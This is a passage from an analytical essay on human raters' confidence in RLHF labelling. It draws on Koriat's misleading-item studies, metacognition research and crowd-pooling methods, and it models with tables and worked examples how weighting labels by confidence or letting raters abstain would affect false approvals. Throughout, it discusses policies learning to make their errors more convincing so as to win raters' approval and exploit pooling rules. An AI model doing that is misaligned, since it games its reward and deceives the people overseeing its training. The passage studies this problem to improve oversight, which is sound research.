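*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments, 11 from Koriat's own laboratory and five from others, in which people were more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones on ordinary items, but less confident in their right answers on misleading items. The tasks include trivia, geography, comparing the lengths of lines, remembering words and sentences, and predicting what other people would prefer. Most people answered the misleading items incorrectly, except in two word-memory experiments, where people got them right 56 to 57% of the time.

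Some of these experiments had only a few items that most participants got wrong, so Koriat also ran a balanced test. He gave 120 students items from five tasks and analysed 62 that most of them got right and 62 that most got wrong. The majority was about the same size in both sets.

| | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Average confidence | 70.0% | 69.8% |
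| Confidence of people who were right | 71.7% | 66.6% |
| Confidence of people who were wrong | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.60 | 0.43 |

An area below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence ratings than correct ones. Over both sets together the area was 0.52, so confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. When Koriat scored the majority answer as if it were correct, the area rose to 0.59.

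People were right more than twice as often in one set as in the other, but their average confidence was almost the same in both. Average confidence was highest on items where people largely agreed, whichever answer they chose, and lowest on items that split them evenly. The same pattern may apply to the programmers who were equally confident about correct and wrong assertions, if some of the wrong assertions fooled nearly everyone and others hardly anyone.

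Financial incentives didn't prevent misplaced confidence either. In an earlier experiment by Koriat, participants bet money on their answers. On consensually wrong items, which most people get wrong, they bet more on their wrong answers than on their right ones, and lost money. A proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports of confidence, could therefore give raters only limited help, because on these items even an honest report is misleading.

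Most questions in daily life favour the right answer, so agreement among considerations is usually a good guide, and Koriat doesn't conclude that people are generally poor judges of what they know. When he drew geography questions at random, people were right 79% of the time and the type-2 area was 0.67. The pattern may also not hold for people who simply know the answer. One of his consensually wrong questions asked whether the capital of Australia was Sydney or Canberra, and a participant told him afterwards that he had lived most of his life in Canberra. A rater who has found the sentence in a passage that refutes the model's argument is in much the same position.

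Other psychologists explain the reversal differently. Brewer and Sampaio argue that people take a vivid or complete memory as a sign of accuracy, and misleading items produce such memories too. Roediger and DeSoto argue that a misleading word seems familiar because it shares many features with words that people did study. Both accounts, like Koriat's, still predict that people are surer of an answer when others are more likely to choose it. Signal detection theory predicts the same when raters' impressions of an output mostly fall above their approval threshold. The prediction for raters therefore doesn't depend on Koriat being right about the mechanism.

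### What this predicts for raters

Raters who judge the same output draw on a shared pool of considerations because they all read the same text. If most of them approve a wrong output, those who approve it should be more confident than those who reject it. This is an inference from Koriat's results, and researchers have not yet tested it on outputs of RLHF-trained models.

The table applies the seven-consideration model to the false approval rates from Wen and colleagues' task-specific run, assuming for simplicity that all wrong outputs are equally convincing. It adds a hypothetical correct output for which 70% of considerations favour approval. A verdict is "strongly supported" if at least six of the seven considerations favour it.

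| Output | Considerations favouring approval | Raters who approve | Strongly supported share of approvals | Strongly supported share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, before training | 46% | 41% | 10% | 16% |
| Wrong, after training | 57% | 65% | 19% | 8% |
| Correct | 70% | 87% | 38% | 3% |

Before training, raters who correctly reject a wrong output are more confident than those who approve it, but after training the reverse is true. Accuracy on wrong outputs falls from 59% to 35%, while the share of all verdicts on them that are strongly supported rises slightly, from 13% to 15%. These shifts take only a modest change in the text, an 11-percentage-point rise in the share of considerations favouring approval.

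A developer who trains on approvals needs to know whether confidence separates false approvals from correct ones. It doesn't help her much to know that the raters who rejected the same output were less sure. In the table, correct approvals are strongly supported about four times as often as false ones before training and twice as often afterwards. Confident approvals would therefore still be more reliable than hesitant ones, though by a smaller margin. The difference would disappear only if raters approved wrong outputs as widely as correct ones.

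RLHF contributes to the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by rewarding models for gaining raters' approval. In Koriat's terms, raters are used to trusting their confidence in environments where the majority is usually right, and they keep doing so where training has produced more convincing errors. After the task-specific run, raters were wrong more often than right, unlike in most settings where people learn how far to trust themselves.

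The confidence chart from that study could provide a rough check, since it includes raters who rejected wrong outputs. If the prediction is right, then after training, raters should be completely certain in a larger share of false approvals than of correct rejections. A proper test would need many raters for each output. An average false approval rate of 65% could mean that about two-thirds of raters approve each wrong output, or that almost all raters approve some wrong outputs and few approve others. Koriat's model predicts different confidence in the two cases.

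### Evidence against the choice

In Koriat's simple model, considerations on both sides count equally, but experiments on perception suggest that people's confidence depends more on the evidence for their choice than on the evidence against it. Zylberberg and colleagues asked people which of two flickering patches was brighter. People were more confident when both patches were brighter, although overall brightness was no evidence for either choice.

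*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2023) repeated the finding. In the first experiment, ten people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Random variation in the display sometimes strengthened the movement in one direction or the other. Extra movement in the direction they chose raised their confidence, but extra movement in the opposite direction had no detectable effect on it. In a second experiment, about 100 people judged flickering patches online. Brightness in the patch they chose raised their confidence more than brightness in the other patch lowered it.

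A simple formula shows how this could affect raters:

confidence = a × (evidence for the choice) − b × (evidence against it)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5, so a rater who already accepts an answer gains 1 unit of confidence from each point in its favour and loses 0.5 from each point against it. An argument that adds two points on each side leaves the balance unchanged but raises her confidence by 1. If the argument adds only the two favourable points, her confidence rises by 2, and other readers become more likely to accept the answer. A one-sided argument could therefore increase both the number of false approvals and raters' confidence in them.

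Going from dots and patches to written arguments is a large extrapolation. The idea does fit the effect of longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although their participants may simply have taken length as a sign of quality.

The bias can also arise without any fault in how people work out their confidence. Mazor and colleagues simulated four kinds of observer that all calculated confidence correctly from the evidence that reached them. Two still showed the bias. For one, stronger signals were noisier, and the other paid more attention to whichever option already looked like the answer.

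The second case resembles a rater who is inclined to approve an argument and spends her three minutes checking the quotations that support it. Her confidence would be reasonable given the evidence she had gathered, but most of that evidence would be from one side. Showing her the opposing case might supply the missing evidence, as it did for the workers Si and colleagues studied, but telling her to be less confident would not.

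The type of question also seems to matter. In other parts of the experiments, people decided whether there was any signal at all, for example whether either patch was brighter than the background. Extra brightness in the second patch made them less likely to say "yes", and less confident when they did, even though it was evidence for "yes". They were treating some supporting evidence as contrary, whereas when choosing between two options they had given too little weight to contrary evidence. Deciding whether an output contains an error is more like detecting a signal than choosing between two options, so the results on choosing may not carry over to raters who do this.

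### Believing a message

Research on lie detection comes closer to a rater's situation, because the judge must decide whether to believe what someone else says. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' accuracy and their confidence, which was not significantly different from zero.

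Judges were also more confident the more they tended to see messages as truthful, whether or not the messages were true. If approving an output is like believing a message, raters should be more confident when they approve than when they reject. That would be bad for training, because raters would be more confident in the kind of verdict that lets errors through.

Two things weaken the comparison. First, confidence and belief could be linked partly because trusting judges are also confident about most things. Comparing each rater's approvals with her own rejections would rule this out. Second, a correlation near zero doesn't show that judges lacked insight, because confidence has little to track when people are mostly guessing. DePaulo and colleagues also found that judges were more confident when rating actual truths than lies, so their confidence was at least somewhat related to whether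 a statement was true.

Judges who had a closer relationship with the sender were also more confident. Raters have no such relationship with a model, but someone who uses one every day might become similarly confident.

### Reporting that no error is present

Approving an output can also be seen as reporting that it contains no error. Psychologists have studied such reports using simple images, and their results suggest that raters should be less sure when they approve.

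Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, showed 35 people patches of visual noise, some containing a faint striped pattern called a grating. People said whether a grating was present and rated their confidence on a six-point scale. They gave the highest rating to 46% of their "yes" answers but only 26% of their "no" answers. Their confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers less well for "no" than for "yes". When the same people judged which way a grating was tilted, there was no such gap between the two responses.

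Mazor and colleagues point out that an image can directly show that a grating (a striped pattern) is present, but not that it is absent. A person can confidently report its absence only if she believes she would have seen it. A rater who approves an output reasons similarly that she would have found an error if there had been one. This works only if she knows how noticeable the model's errors are. If training makes them subtler, she may still trust her search even though it no longer finds them.

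The effect is common but not universal. In *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2021), Mazor, Moran and Fleming tested whether it extends to smaller features and to broken expectations. They ran six planned experiments with at least 106 people each and, as a check, a seventh with gratings and noise. In the table, the first item in each pair has the extra feature or breaks the expectation.

| Pair | Surer when reporting | Type-2 area, first and second item |
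|---|---|---|
| Grating, noise | Grating | 0.75, 0.68 |
| Q, O | Q | 0.72, 0.68 |
| C, O | C | 0.70, 0.75 |
| Tilted line, vertical line | Tilted line | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Curved line, straight line | Curved line | 0.76, 0.75 |
| Upward-tilted cube, downward-tilted cube | No difference | 0.75, 0.72 |
| Flipped N, normal N | Normal N | 0.71, 0.71 |

People were usually surer when they reported the extra feature, but their insight was clearly better only for the grating. The gap for Q and O was no larger than a standard signal detection model would predict from people's response habits and accuracy. For C and O the gap was reversed. The researchers treat the open ends of a C as its extra feature, but a C is also an O with a piece missing, so it can be hard to say which item counts as the absence.

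The results for the two kinds of N are a reason to be careful about comparing approval to reporting absence. People were surer when they reported the familiar, normal N than the faulty one. Some errors in AI outputs, such as an invented quotation, are like an object that shouldn't be there. Others, such as a step in an argument that doesn't quite follow, are departures from what is normal. With the second kind, a fluent and familiar-looking output might make raters more confident in approving it, as the normal N did.

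Results also vary between experiments with similar tasks. In the 2023 study, Mazor and colleagues found that the type-2 area was 0.11 higher for "present" than for "absent" reports with moving dots, but only 0.02 higher with flickering patches, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. People were more confident in their "present" reports in both experiments.

Why people miss something may matter as much as whether they report presence or absence. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, asked 35 students whether a picture in a rapid sequence contained an animal. In some trials the researchers scrambled the picture to make the animal hard to see. In others the picture was clear but came just after another target, when people's attention often lapses. Accuracy was about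 70% in both conditions, but people's confidence better separated right from wrong "no" answers when the problem was attention. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). Kellij and colleagues can explain it with signal detection theory, because impressions of the scrambled animals appear to have varied more from trial to trial.

Raters who miss an error because they had no time to read a paragraph may know that they skipped it and lower their confidence accordingly. They get no such warning when they read the paragraph carefully and find the error convincing. Better working conditions would reduce the errors missed through skipping. If feedback training replaces those errors with ones that convince careful readers, raters will be less able to tell which approvals to doubt.

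### Which pattern should raters follow?

Research on absence suggests that raters should be less sure of approvals than of rejections, while research on lie detection suggests the reverse. The difference probably comes from what counts as proof in each task. A single failed test shows that a program is wrong, but no number of passed tests can prove it right, so programmers should be surer when they reject. Someone judging an argument about a long passage may never find a decisive flaw, while the argument's quotations and statistics give her reasons to approve.

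Wen and colleagues found that question-answering raters were more certain than programmers, who were hesitant, which fits this explanation. But the two groups worked under different pay schemes, and the researchers did not compare approvals with rejections.

Koriat's work suggests another explanation, that people are surer of whichever verdict is more common. If the judges in lie-detection studies believed most messages, this tendency alone could have made them surer when they believed a message. It cannot easily explain the grating results, because participants in the 2020 experiment reported a grating on only 49% of trials.

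Researchers could separate these explanations using outputs that about half of raters approve. For those outputs, Koriat's model predicts equal confidence in approvals and rejections. If approving is like reporting that something is absent, raters who reject should be more confident. If it is like believing a message, raters who approve should be more confident. The same raters should give both approvals and rejections, with their confidence scored by a proper scoring rule. Researchers could also ask some raters whether the output is correct and others whether it contains an error. If the wording changed which verdict raters were more confident in, developers could make doubts about approvals easier to notice just by rewording the question.

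Finding outputs that divide raters evenly would take more labels than developers usually collect. NVIDIA used at most five raters per output. With five raters, an output that 80% of all raters would approve gets three or fewer approvals about a quarter of the time, so it can look like one that divides opinion. Even with 20 raters, the standard error on an even split is about 11 percentage points.

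## Would weighting labels by confidence reduce exploitable false approvals?

If confident approvals are right more often than hesitant ones, a developer could give them more weight in training. A false approval that the rater doubted would then reward the error less. This should help with many outputs, but it could backfire on those whose errors convince most raters.

### Putting confidence into the loss

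A reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores fit the raters' choices badly. Suppose a rater has compared two answers, and let Δ be the score of the answer she preferred minus the score of the other. The usual loss is

plain: −log σ(Δ)

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice she made. Her confidence can enter as a weight w, as her stated probability q that she chose the better answer, or as a margin m:

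weight: −w log σ(Δ)

soft label: −[q log σ(Δ) + (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)]

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the label three times. A soft label q sets a target for the gap Δ between the two scores. If q is 0.75, the loss is lowest when Δ is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if q is 0.5, it is lowest when the scores are equal. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of loss for simulated robots, with an even split as the only intermediate label. A margin keeps the loss high until the preferred answer's score is well ahead, so it pushes the scores further apart.

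Margins can make a shared mistake worse even when confidence carries no information. In the earlier case, 70% of raters preferred a wrong but fluent answer. The plain loss puts that answer ahead by 0.85, and a model trained with a penalty weight τ of 0.5 gives it 84% of the time. If all the raters are equally sure and every label has a margin of 1, the margin only strengthens the majority's preference. The lead grows to 1.43, and the trained model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time.

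The same losses work for verdicts on single outputs if the output's score replaces Δ, with its sign reversed when the rater rejects the output. The best-fitting score is then the logarithm of the ratio of weighted approvals to weighted rejections.

### Rewarding confident approval

With any of these changes, the reward model learns to predict confident approval, and the policy (the language model in training) is rewarded for confident approval instead of approval alone. An output can then gain reward without changing any rater's verdict, by making the raters who approve it more confident or the raters who reject it less confident.

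The Gaussian example from the discussion of measurement shows what a developer might gain from weighting labels by confidence. In it, training makes the model's errors harder to see, while the rater's thresholds for approval and for high confidence stay the same. The table compares how often she approves correct and wrong outputs.

| Correct approvals for each false one, with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs | Before training | After training |
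|---|---|---|
| Counting every approval | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Counting only highly confident approvals | 22 | 3.2 |

After training, the rater approves 84% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, which gives the ratio of 1.7. She approves 50% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones with high confidence, which gives the ratio of 3.2. If the developer gives the rater's hesitant approvals a weight of zero and keeps her rejections, the score gap between a correct and a wrong output rises from 1.67 to 2.30. If the policy initially gave each equally often and τ is 0.5, it would give the wrong one 1.0% of the time after further training, instead of 3.4%.

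That is an improvement, but 3.2 to 1 is still worse than the 5.3 to 1 that plain approvals gave before training. The policy can still gain by making errors more convincing. If impressions of wrong outputs rose by another half a standard deviation, her approvals of them would rise from 50% to 69%, and her highly confident approvals would nearly double, from 16% to 31%. The ratios would fall to 1.2 to 1 for all approvals and 1.6 to 1 for highly confident ones. If wrong outputs came to look as good as correct ones, both ratios would be 1 to 1 and weighting would not help.

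### When the surer raters are wrong

In the Gaussian example, confidence still points the right way. It may not when several people judge the same misleading output. Suppose six raters approve a wrong output with a confidence of 0.9 and four reject it with a confidence of 0.7. Without weights, its approval share is 60%. With each verdict weighted by confidence, it is

(6 × 0.9) / (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7) = 5.4 / 8.2 = 66%

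Soft labels give the same result. Six raters put the probability that the output is correct at 0.9 and four put it at 0.3, which averages 0.66. Weights that increase more steeply with confidence c do more harm here, but they would do more good if the raters who rejected the output were more confident than those who approved it.

| Weight on each verdict | Approvers at 0.9, rejecters at 0.7 | Approvers at 0.7, rejecters at 0.9 |
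|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 60% |
| c | 66% | 54% |
| 2c − 1 | 75% | 43% |
| ln[c / (1 − c)] | 80% | 37% |

The weight in the last row is optimal for independent judges whose stated confidence is exactly right. Raters who have all read the same persuasive argument are not independent, and the argument may have made them more confident as well as more likely to approve.

A higher approval share for a wrong output doesn't necessarily mean training will favour it, because correct outputs may gain more. Counting only strongly supported verdicts raises a wrong output's approval share from 65% to 81% in the seven-consideration version of Koriat's model, with the false approval rate taken from Wen and colleagues' task-specific run. But it also raises the correct output's share from 87% to 99%, so the gap between their scores grows from 1.3 to 3.0.

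Weighting doesn't help in the same way with direct comparisons, the usual data for RLHF, because every vote for the wrong answer is a vote against the right one. If 57% of the considerations favour the wrong answer, the same weighting again raises its share from 65% to 81%, and its lead in score rises from 0.62 to 1.48. Koriat's model implies that raters who side with the majority are usually more confident, so weighting would enlarge the majority in nearly every comparison, whether or not the majority was right.

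Weighting therefore works only if confidence stays informative on the outputs that the policy moves towards. When raters judge single outputs, they must remain surer of correct approvals than of false ones. When they compare outputs, those who choose the right answer must be surer than those who choose the wrong one. Meeting these conditions on the starting model's outputs does not guarantee meeting them after training. In the Gaussian example, soft labels based on the rater's accuracy before training would overstate the evidence in her highly confident and hesitant approvals after training, when the hesitant ones would be no more accurate than chance.

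*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula for how accurate a person becomes by accepting an AI's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise keeping her own. The formula also applies to two raters. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the developer follows the first rater when she is fairly sure and the second otherwise. The result depends on the area under the first rater's type-2 curve, which measures how well her confidence separates her correct judgments from her errors. If the area is 0.76, accuracy rises to 78%. At 0.5, accuracy stays at 70%. At 0.43, the value Koriat found for items that most people got wrong, accuracy falls to 68%.

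The data from Wen and colleagues don't establish whether weighting labels by confidence would reduce exploitable false approvals. Giving extra weight to labels made with complete certainty would have discounted many of the new false approvals in programming, but not the fully certain ones in question answering.

### Pooling people's judgments

Koriat tested the rule of following the more confident person in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015). He had 40 pairs of students judge which of two irregular lines was longer, and another 40 pairs answer true-or-false geography questions. He deliberately included items that mislead most people. Each student answered alone and rated their confidence, then the pair agreed on a joint answer.

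Over all the items, the more confident member of each pair was right 61.8% of the time and the less confident one 60.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Following the more confident member improved on the average student for items that most people got right, but lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 30.8% for items that most people got wrong. About two-fifths of the items were of the second kind, far more than among ordinary questions. In earlier simulated pairs with randomly chosen questions, following the more confident member had been more accurate than even the better member alone. How well this works for raters would depend on how many of the model's outputs mislead most of them.

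In the geography experiment, discussion among the students raised accuracy from 79% to 89% on the items that most people got right, but lowered it from 34% to 21% on the others. The students also became more confident in their joint answers, including wrong ones. If a laboratory asked two raters to confer over a disputed label, a misleading output could end up with two false approvals instead of one false approval and one correct rejection. Koriat notes, however, that groups do better on problems where someone who has the right answer can prove it. For example, a programmer can use a failing test to prove that code is wrong.

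Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They imagine asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Each person has one private clue and knows how common such clues would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. For some values of these frequencies, the two questions produce identical votes and confidence.

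| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ. People who know Philadelphia as a large historic city expect nearly everyone to vote yes, and those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predict. The researchers' rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

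They tested the surprisingly popular rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. On the 290 questions for which they also measured confidence, the rule made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. These figures imply that confidence weighting alone removed about 15% of the majority vote's errors. The rule also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the higher average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

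For AI outputs, a developer could ask each rater what share of the others would approve. If 65% approved a wrong output but raters had predicted 80% on average, the rule would reject it. This would work best when a few raters notice a flaw and realise that most people will miss it. The rule would do little for an error that nobody notices, and it needs several raters per output. Prelec and colleagues did not test it on AI outputs, and a policy trained against the rule might learn to exploit it.

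*Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that estimates the unknown true labels together with each worker's accuracy and confidence habits. It makes an initial estimate of the labels, uses it to estimate those habits, revises the labels, and repeats. For each worker, the model includes the probability of reporting high confidence when she answers "yes" and the truth is "no". If "yes" means approval, this is the share of her false approvals that she makes with high confidence.

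In one test, 100 online workers named the birds in ten photographs, choosing between two names for each. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.455), but many were overconfident or underconfident. The researchers therefore classed each confidence rating as high or low relative to that worker's median. This is a sensible precaution for RLHF too, since raw confidence weights would favor raters who habitually claim to be sure. With five or ten workers per photograph, the models that used confidence beat both a majority vote and a standard model of worker reliability. With 50, a majority vote did equally well. In a second test, with 120 general-knowledge questions, using confidence helped with about five workers per question but not with ten.

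Developers usually have five or fewer raters per output, so the encouraging results with small groups are the relevant ones. But the method had no gold labels to learn from. Baba, in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (2018), warns that most methods of estimating workers' reliability often fail when the majority is wrong, because they assume that workers who agree with the majority are reliable. If most raters fell for the same kinds of error, such an algorithm could treat their false approvals as correct and conclude that the most confident of them were the most reliable. Adding outputs with gold labels would help, provided they contained the same kinds of error.

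*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) argues that developers need not collect confidence ratings. In its theoretical model, workers answer yes-or-no questions or skip them, and those who answer more questions get more weight. Confidence ratings don't change the best weights, and rounding them to a few levels adds noise to estimates of how accurate the workers are. But the model assumes that workers are honest and questions are equally difficult. It also gives all of a worker's answers the same weight, so knowing which answers the worker doubted could not improve its results much. The finding is a reason not to use confidence as a general measure of worker quality, but it provides little evidence about weighting individual verdicts by confidence.

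### What developers have tried

Preference training has mostly used strength of preference instead of confidence. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained its open chat models, describes over a million comparisons, each rated "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The last rating combines small differences in quality with uncertainty, so an annotator who was certain that two answers were equally good would use the same label as one who had no idea which was right.

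Meta used these ratings to set margins, with larger margins for stronger preferences. This made the helpfulness reward model agree with annotators' choices more often, especially where the two answers clearly differed. On Meta's helpfulness test, the model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time for "significantly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better/unsure". Strong preferences were more predictable, but a mistake that most annotators made confidently would be predictable too. Meta also collected new comparisons every week from its latest models, because reward models can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those they learned from. For the same reason, a developer who weights labels by confidence would need to keep checking confidence on new outputs.

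Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of these losses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After removing disputed and tied comparisons, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they trained reward models on about 6,800 comparisons, using the plain loss, a margin, or a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of preference. They scored the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Its reasoning section pairs correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems, so it comes closest to testing whether a reward model favours errors.

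| Loss | Overall, ordinary start | Reasoning, ordinary start | Overall, start from helpfulness model | Reasoning, start from helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 96.7 |

Weighting had the best overall score from both starting points, by about one point. On reasoning, it did worse than the plain loss when training began from the ordinary start, but better when the reward model had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings. The higher overall scores therefore don't show that weighting made reward models better at rejecting wrong answers. The differences are also small enough that another training run might change the order.

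Other researchers have replaced human ratings with the reward model's own confidence, which is cheaper. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins this way and reports better accuracy. Xue and colleagues use several reward models and give more weight to those that are more confident about a given input. Their annotators were 100 computer scripts that made random mistakes, so the experiments did not test the method on errors that fool most people. A reward model that has learned to favour such errors may be confident about them, and a margin based on its confidence would then push the scores further in the wrong direction.

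Response time is another possible substitute, since people often take longer over difficult choices. Oyama and colleagues suggest comparing self-reported confidence with signals like this, which need no extra work from the rater. But response time may not expose convincing errors. In Koriat's experiment with lines, students took an average of 23.5 seconds on items that most people got right and 26.4 seconds on items that most people got wrong. Raters in the question-answering study by Wen and colleagues used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so response time could not have revealed the change there. Long answers also take longer to read, so a developer would at least have to adjust for length.

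Work on annotators' pay has concentrated on effort. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring whether annotators are consistent with themselves, because preference data typically has no true label to check against. They compare two ways of paying for quality, a fixed bonus and pay that rises steadily with the monitored score. Both approach the ideal result as the company checks more labels. Checking four times as many cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus. These schemes should discourage careless labelling, but they would not stop a careful annotator from making the same convincing mistake twice. They also don't pay her for reporting her doubts honestly, as a proper scoring rule would.

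None of these preference-training studies measured false approvals by people after training with confidence-weighted labels. Meta measured agreement with annotators, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark, and Xue and colleagues used simulated tasks. The pooling experiments compared people's answers with the truth, but the questions stayed the same under every pooling rule, whereas a policy changes its outputs in response to the reward. A direct test would train two policies from the same labels, one with confidence weights and one without, and compare new raters' judgments of both policies' outputs with gold labels. The researchers would need to report each policy's error rate as well as its false approval rate.

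## Would letting raters abstain reduce exploitable false approvals?

Letting raters abstain is simpler than weighting labels by confidence, because the developer doesn't have to decide how much each degree of doubt should count. A rater who doubts her verdict doesn't give one. If the developer leaves the skipped outputs out of training, the effect is the same as giving doubtful verdicts a weight of zero. Abstention shares the main weakness of weighting, since a rater has no reason to skip an incorrect output that has convinced her.

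### When a rater should abstain

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned separate losses to errors, refusals to answer and correct readings. Chow (1970) gave the rule its usual form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) restate the rule for errors with different losses. A developer needs this version if false approvals do more damage than false rejections.

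Let p be the probability that an output is correct, A the cost of a false approval, R the cost of a false rejection and s the cost of abstaining. Approving costs (1 − p)A on average, and rejecting costs pR. The rater should therefore

approve if p > 1 − s/A

reject if p < s/R

abstain if p lies in between

Abstaining makes sense only if s is less than AR/(A + R), which is half the penalty for an error when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. The table sets R at 1 and s at 0.2.

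| Cost of a false approval | Approve above, if raters can't abstain | Approve above, if they can | Reject below, if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 20% |

When raters can abstain and false approvals become more harmful, only the threshold for approval rises. Raters abstain on some outputs they would have approved, and reject the same outputs as before. If they can't abstain, they have to reject more outputs, including many that are probably correct.

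A rater doesn't need to know p exactly to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. The developer also doesn't have to set a penalty for a missing label. Franc and colleagues prove that if the developer instead sets a maximum error rate for the labels that remain, or a minimum share of labels to keep, the best policy is still to rank outputs by expected loss and abstain above some cut-off.

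### What to do with a skipped output

The Gaussian example shows that much depends on what the developer does next. After training, the rater hesitantly approves 34% of correct outputs and 34% of wrong ones. Suppose she now abstains on those. If half of all outputs are wrong, each output she skips has a 38% to 62% chance of being correct, so she is following Chow's rule with abstentions penalized 38% as much as errors.

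The table compares five treatments of these outputs. The score gap is the reward model's score for a correct output minus its score for a wrong one. As before, the policy initially produces correct and wrong outputs equally often, and τ is 0.5. The last column shows the gap if impressions of wrong outputs rise by another half standard deviation.

| Treatment of hesitant approvals | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Score gap | Wrong outputs from the trained policy | Gap if errors become more convincing |
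|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as approvals | 84% | 50% | 1.67 | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| Drop | 76% | 24% | 2.30 | 1.0% | 1.15 |
| Count as rejections | 50% | 16% | 1.67 | 3.4% | 0.81 |
| Count as half an approval | 67% | 33% | 1.42 | 5.5% | 0.71 |
| Send to an expert who is always right | 84% | 16% | 3.34 | 0.1% | 2.47 |

Counting abstentions as rejections cuts the false approval rate from 50% to 16%, but it doesn't improve training, because the approval rate for correct outputs also falls and the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect outputs stays the same. The gap is exactly unchanged because the example is symmetric, but the example still shows that a lower false approval rate doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

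Counting each abstention as half an approval is worse than not letting raters abstain, because it pulls both scores towards the middle. Dropping abstentions widens the gap between them but loses a third of the labels. To replace those labels, the developer would have to show raters about 52 more outputs for every 100.

Sending the skipped outputs to an expert works best, since the expert replaces labels that were no better than chance. With 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, she would check about 68 and find 34 of the 50 false approvals. If she checked 68 approvals at random, she would find only about 25. But about eight of those would be approvals the rater had made with high confidence, which an expert who sees only skipped outputs would never find.

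Expert review adds to labelling time. If raters spent three minutes on each output, as in the question-answering task in the study by Wen and colleagues, and an expert spent 15 minutes on a third of the outputs, total labelling time would be about 2.7 times what it would be without the expert.

### Outputs that nobody labels

Dropping abstentions can also make a reward model favour outputs that are hard to check. The Gaussian example doesn't show this problem because the rater abstains equally often on correct and wrong outputs, and her remaining verdicts are evenly split between approvals and rejections. With real outputs, such as arguments about long passages, reasons to approve may be much easier to find than reasons to reject.

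Suppose a policy produces two kinds of answer. The first kind is easy to check and right 70% of the time, and raters approve 70% of these answers. The second kind is hard to check and right half the time. Out of 100 hard-to-check answers, raters confidently approve 20, of which 8 are wrong, and confidently reject 5, of which 1 is right. They skip the other 75.

If the developer drops the skipped answers, 20 of the 25 remaining verdicts (80%) are approvals. The reward model then scores hard-to-check answers 0.54 higher than easy ones. With τ at 0.5, a policy that began by giving both kinds equally often would end up giving hard-to-check answers 75% of the time, and its accuracy would fall from 60% to 55%. This could happen even if every rater behaved sensibly, and even though most of the hard-to-check answers never received a false approval.

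The developer can correct much of this bias without having an expert check every skipped answer. If an expert checks a random fifth of the 75 skipped answers and each of her labels counts five times, the approval share for hard-to-check answers falls to about 57%. That is below the 70% for easy answers but still above the true 50%, because the raters' confident mistakes remain. The sample has to be random, because the bias would return if the expert chose the skipped answers that looked quickest to check.

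### Paying raters to skip

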